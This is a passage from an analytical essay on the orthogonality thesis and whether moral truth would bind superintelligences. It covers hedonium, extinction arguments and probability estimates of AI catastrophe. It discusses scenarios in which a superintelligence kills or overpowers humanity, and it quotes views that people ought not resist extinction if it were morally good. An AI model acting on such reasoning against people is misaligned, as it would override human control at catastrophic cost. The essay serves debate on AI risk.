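A nihilist machine's behaviour would depend on whether beliefs can remove motives. On the Humean theory, a machine that wanted paperclips could decide that they were worthless and carry on making them, as a smoker may think cigarettes worthless and still want one. But someone who thinks that moral beliefs motivate by themselves may also think that believing nothing is worth doing would remove every motive, in which case the machine would stop working. Its owners would probably scrap it and train others until they got one that kept going, perhaps because it never considered whether anything was worth doing.

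Nihilism gives a machine no more reason to stop than to continue. A reader of Danaher's post mentions Stanisław Lem's story "Golem XIV", in which a computer can come to question every principle its makers gave it. Golem has no fixed tasks and no feelings, but it still has the goal of finding out what its existence is, which is why it takes up philosophy.

Arbital discusses an argument in the other direction, from paperclip maximisers to nihilism. If a true moral argument must convince everyone, and no moral argument would convince a paperclip maximiser, then there are no true moral arguments. Arbital replies that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't care whether arguments have to convince everyone, so the argument fails by its own standard. A moral realist can also deny that moral truths must move everyone who hears them.

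### If the moral truth is bad for humans

Bostrom suggests that if hedonistic utilitarianism were true and a superintelligence acted on it, the machine might turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the other hundred billion galaxies become hedonium. This would give up only about a hundred-billionth of the pleasure.

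In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant, since they would be the same either way. He supposes that 10²⁴ beings could thrive in the Milky Way if people kept it, while hedonium could support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. For every being that lived there, about 10²¹ happier ones would never exist. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive, though he admits he too would prefer to keep the Milky Way.

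A participant in Grace's reading group called it "profoundly uncaring/inhuman" to deny people one galaxy after they had given away the rest. He added that if the universe is infinite, adding a finite amount of pleasure may not change the total. Someone else pointed out that no finite action would then matter, which would excuse far worse acts than keeping a galaxy.

People could keep the Milky Way only if they could choose the machine's goals. Häggström says that if utilitarianism were true and every superintelligence had to act on it, building one would doom humanity. People would then be safer if the motivating belief objection were wrong.

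Häggström also describes a bleaker possibility, in which every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure and people have evolved to believe, wrongly, that they are happy. The highest achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, in a world with no sentient beings, so a utilitarian machine would try to exterminate them all.

Dung suggests in a footnote that if humanity's extinction were morally good, "we probably ought not to resist it". *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, an online essay that defends a version of the objection, likewise holds that if killing us is objectively good, we should be killed. This conclusion is hard to deny if utilitarianism is true, but other moral theories may permit people to resist even when their deaths would make the world better. Many people think, for example, that a patient may refuse to give up his organs even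 if they would save five others.

The reply also offers little practical guidance. If a machine announced that everyone ought to die, it might have discovered a moral truth, but it might also be mistaken or lying. People could check its conclusion only against their own moral beliefs, so a true morality very different from theirs would look like an error. Some people would want their children to live even if they were convinced the machine was right. Bostrom acknowledges that preferring to keep the Milky Way for humanity means not always putting morality first.

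### Possible machines and likely machines

Part of the disagreement about orthogonality comes from the word itself. To call two things orthogonal can mean that they *could* vary independently or that they *do*. A tall person can be light and a short person heavy, but taller people still tend to weigh more. Someone who thinks that intelligence favours good goals might be making any of these claims:

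- No superintelligence could have bad goals.
- Most possible superintelligences would not have bad goals.
- The superintelligences that people are likely to build would not have bad goals.

Only the claim that no superintelligence could have bad goals contradicts Bostrom's thesis. It would also be the most reassuring, provided the true morality is good for people, because then even a careless or malicious company couldn't build a dangerous superintelligence.

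"Most possible superintelligences" is hard to define because there is no agreed way to count them. Arbital argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one to have any given property. This is some reason to think that a paperclip maximiser is possible, though Arbital calls it an "exceptionally generic" argument. We can infer little from it about what engineers will build, just as we can't infer that most published books are gibberish from the fact that almost all possible strings of a million letters are.

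People who warn about AI need more than the orthogonality thesis. They need to show a substantial chance that someone will build a superintelligence with bad goals, and that it would overcome human resistance. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the risk of extinction depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. A theorem about which minds are possible wouldn't answer any of these questions. Armstrong accepts that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

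Optimists can use the thesis too. Arbital concludes from it that it is possible to build a nice AI and that an AI that turns out badly won't become nice by itself. Someone who expects engineers to succeed needs the first conclusion but doesn't need a theory about moral truth.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks separating intelligence from goals that completely normally takes some effort, so he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

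Aaronson's main argument is that education has improved people's goals as well as helping them to get what they already wanted. If knowledge did only the latter, it would be better to keep anyone with bad goals ignorant. He thinks education has widened people's sympathies and contributed to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* replies that most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them, and that knowledge helps them to achieve these. The reply may understate how much people can change. Someone who reads a former slave's memoir may come to care about people she had never thought about, but she already cared about somebody, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't.

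Aaronson also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. He thinks the Allies won partly because their better cause attracted more of the best scientists and thinkers. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals, since the Nazis persecuted many of those scientists for being Jewish, which gave them good reason to oppose Hitler whatever their abilities. Armstrong's own list of scientists is more mixed, and includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Neither man chose his examples at random, and all of them concern humans.

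Aaronson doubts that powerful AIs will pursue a single goal. He suggests that a machine would not kill people for their iron if one of its goals were to seek and apply wisdom. That may well be true, but somebody would first have to give the machine that goal.

### How to act when the answer is uncertain

Danaher is inclined to accept some version of the motivating belief objection. He still advises people to proceed for the time being "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true, because there are decent objections to both moral realism and internalism and a great deal is at stake. Following his advice will have wasted some effort if superintelligences would be good anyway, but if they wouldn't be, people who ignore it may all die. This comparison isn't enough to decide how much delay to accept if a superintelligence could also cure diseases that are killing people now. That requires at least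 rough probabilities.

Let *p* be the probability that the objection is right, *r* the risk of catastrophe if it is wrong, and *s* the risk if it is right. The overall risk is then

(1 − *p*) × *r* + *p* × *s*.

Häggström makes this point without the formula. He gives some probability to moral truth compelling every superintelligence, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

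*The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%, and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%. It says that someone who was 99% sure that AI would kill everyone, but found the paper's arguments plausible, should lower that probability to about 50%. The arithmetic is right if *s*, the chance that AI would kill everyone if the thesis is false, is zero (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.5). But *s* would be higher if the true morality might favour human extinction, or if a machine could become dangerous before it was intelligent enough to discover that morality. If *s* were 10%, the overall probability would be about 55%. The reduction would also be too large if the person's 99% already took the objection into account.

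The essay's figures for moral realism are more questionable. It gives realism a probability of 85%, then adds a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. It gives the wager a 50% chance of working, so the chance that realism is false and the wager fails is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The essay concludes that realism has a 92.5% chance of being true, but this is the chance that either realism is true or the wager works. The chance that there are moral truths for a machine to discover is still 85%. The wager also assumes that nothing would matter without realism. A commenter objects that denying realism is closer to saying that rocks don't have morality. Someone can believe that and still care very much whether people die.

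If the essay's 50% rests entirely on moral realism and the four links, the probability that all four links hold, given realism, must be about 59% (0.5 ÷ 0.85). If the links are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 88%, given that the earlier ones hold (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6). That is high for the claim that moral beliefs motivate every possible mind, since many specialists in metaethics reject internalism. But parts of the essay are about what a machine trained by current methods would probably do, and 50% is easier to defend for that weaker claim.

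A later essay by the same author, *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. This is the product of five probabilities: that people build superintelligent agents (90%), that current training methods don't make them safe (30%), that researchers don't find another way (30%), that no near-disaster leads to a ban, and that the AI is able to kill everyone (80%). The essay describes the chance of a ban as about a coin flip, which would give 3.2%, but a result of 2.6% requires a chance of about 60%.

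A commenter objects that if one of these estimates is wrong, the others probably are too. The essay says that each probability assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, but it still gives researchers a 70% chance of success, the same as it gives current methods. If current methods had failed, that would suggest the problem was hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, so that each approach has a 95% chance of working, or hard, so that each has a 45% chance. Each approach still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance that both fail rises from 9% to about 15%, and the total from 2.6% to about 4.4%.

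None of the five steps depends on a machine discovering moral truth. The author is now optimistic mainly because training rewards AI models for behaviour people like, but still compares a 2.6% risk to being driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven, and argues that the world should do much more to prevent a catastrophe.
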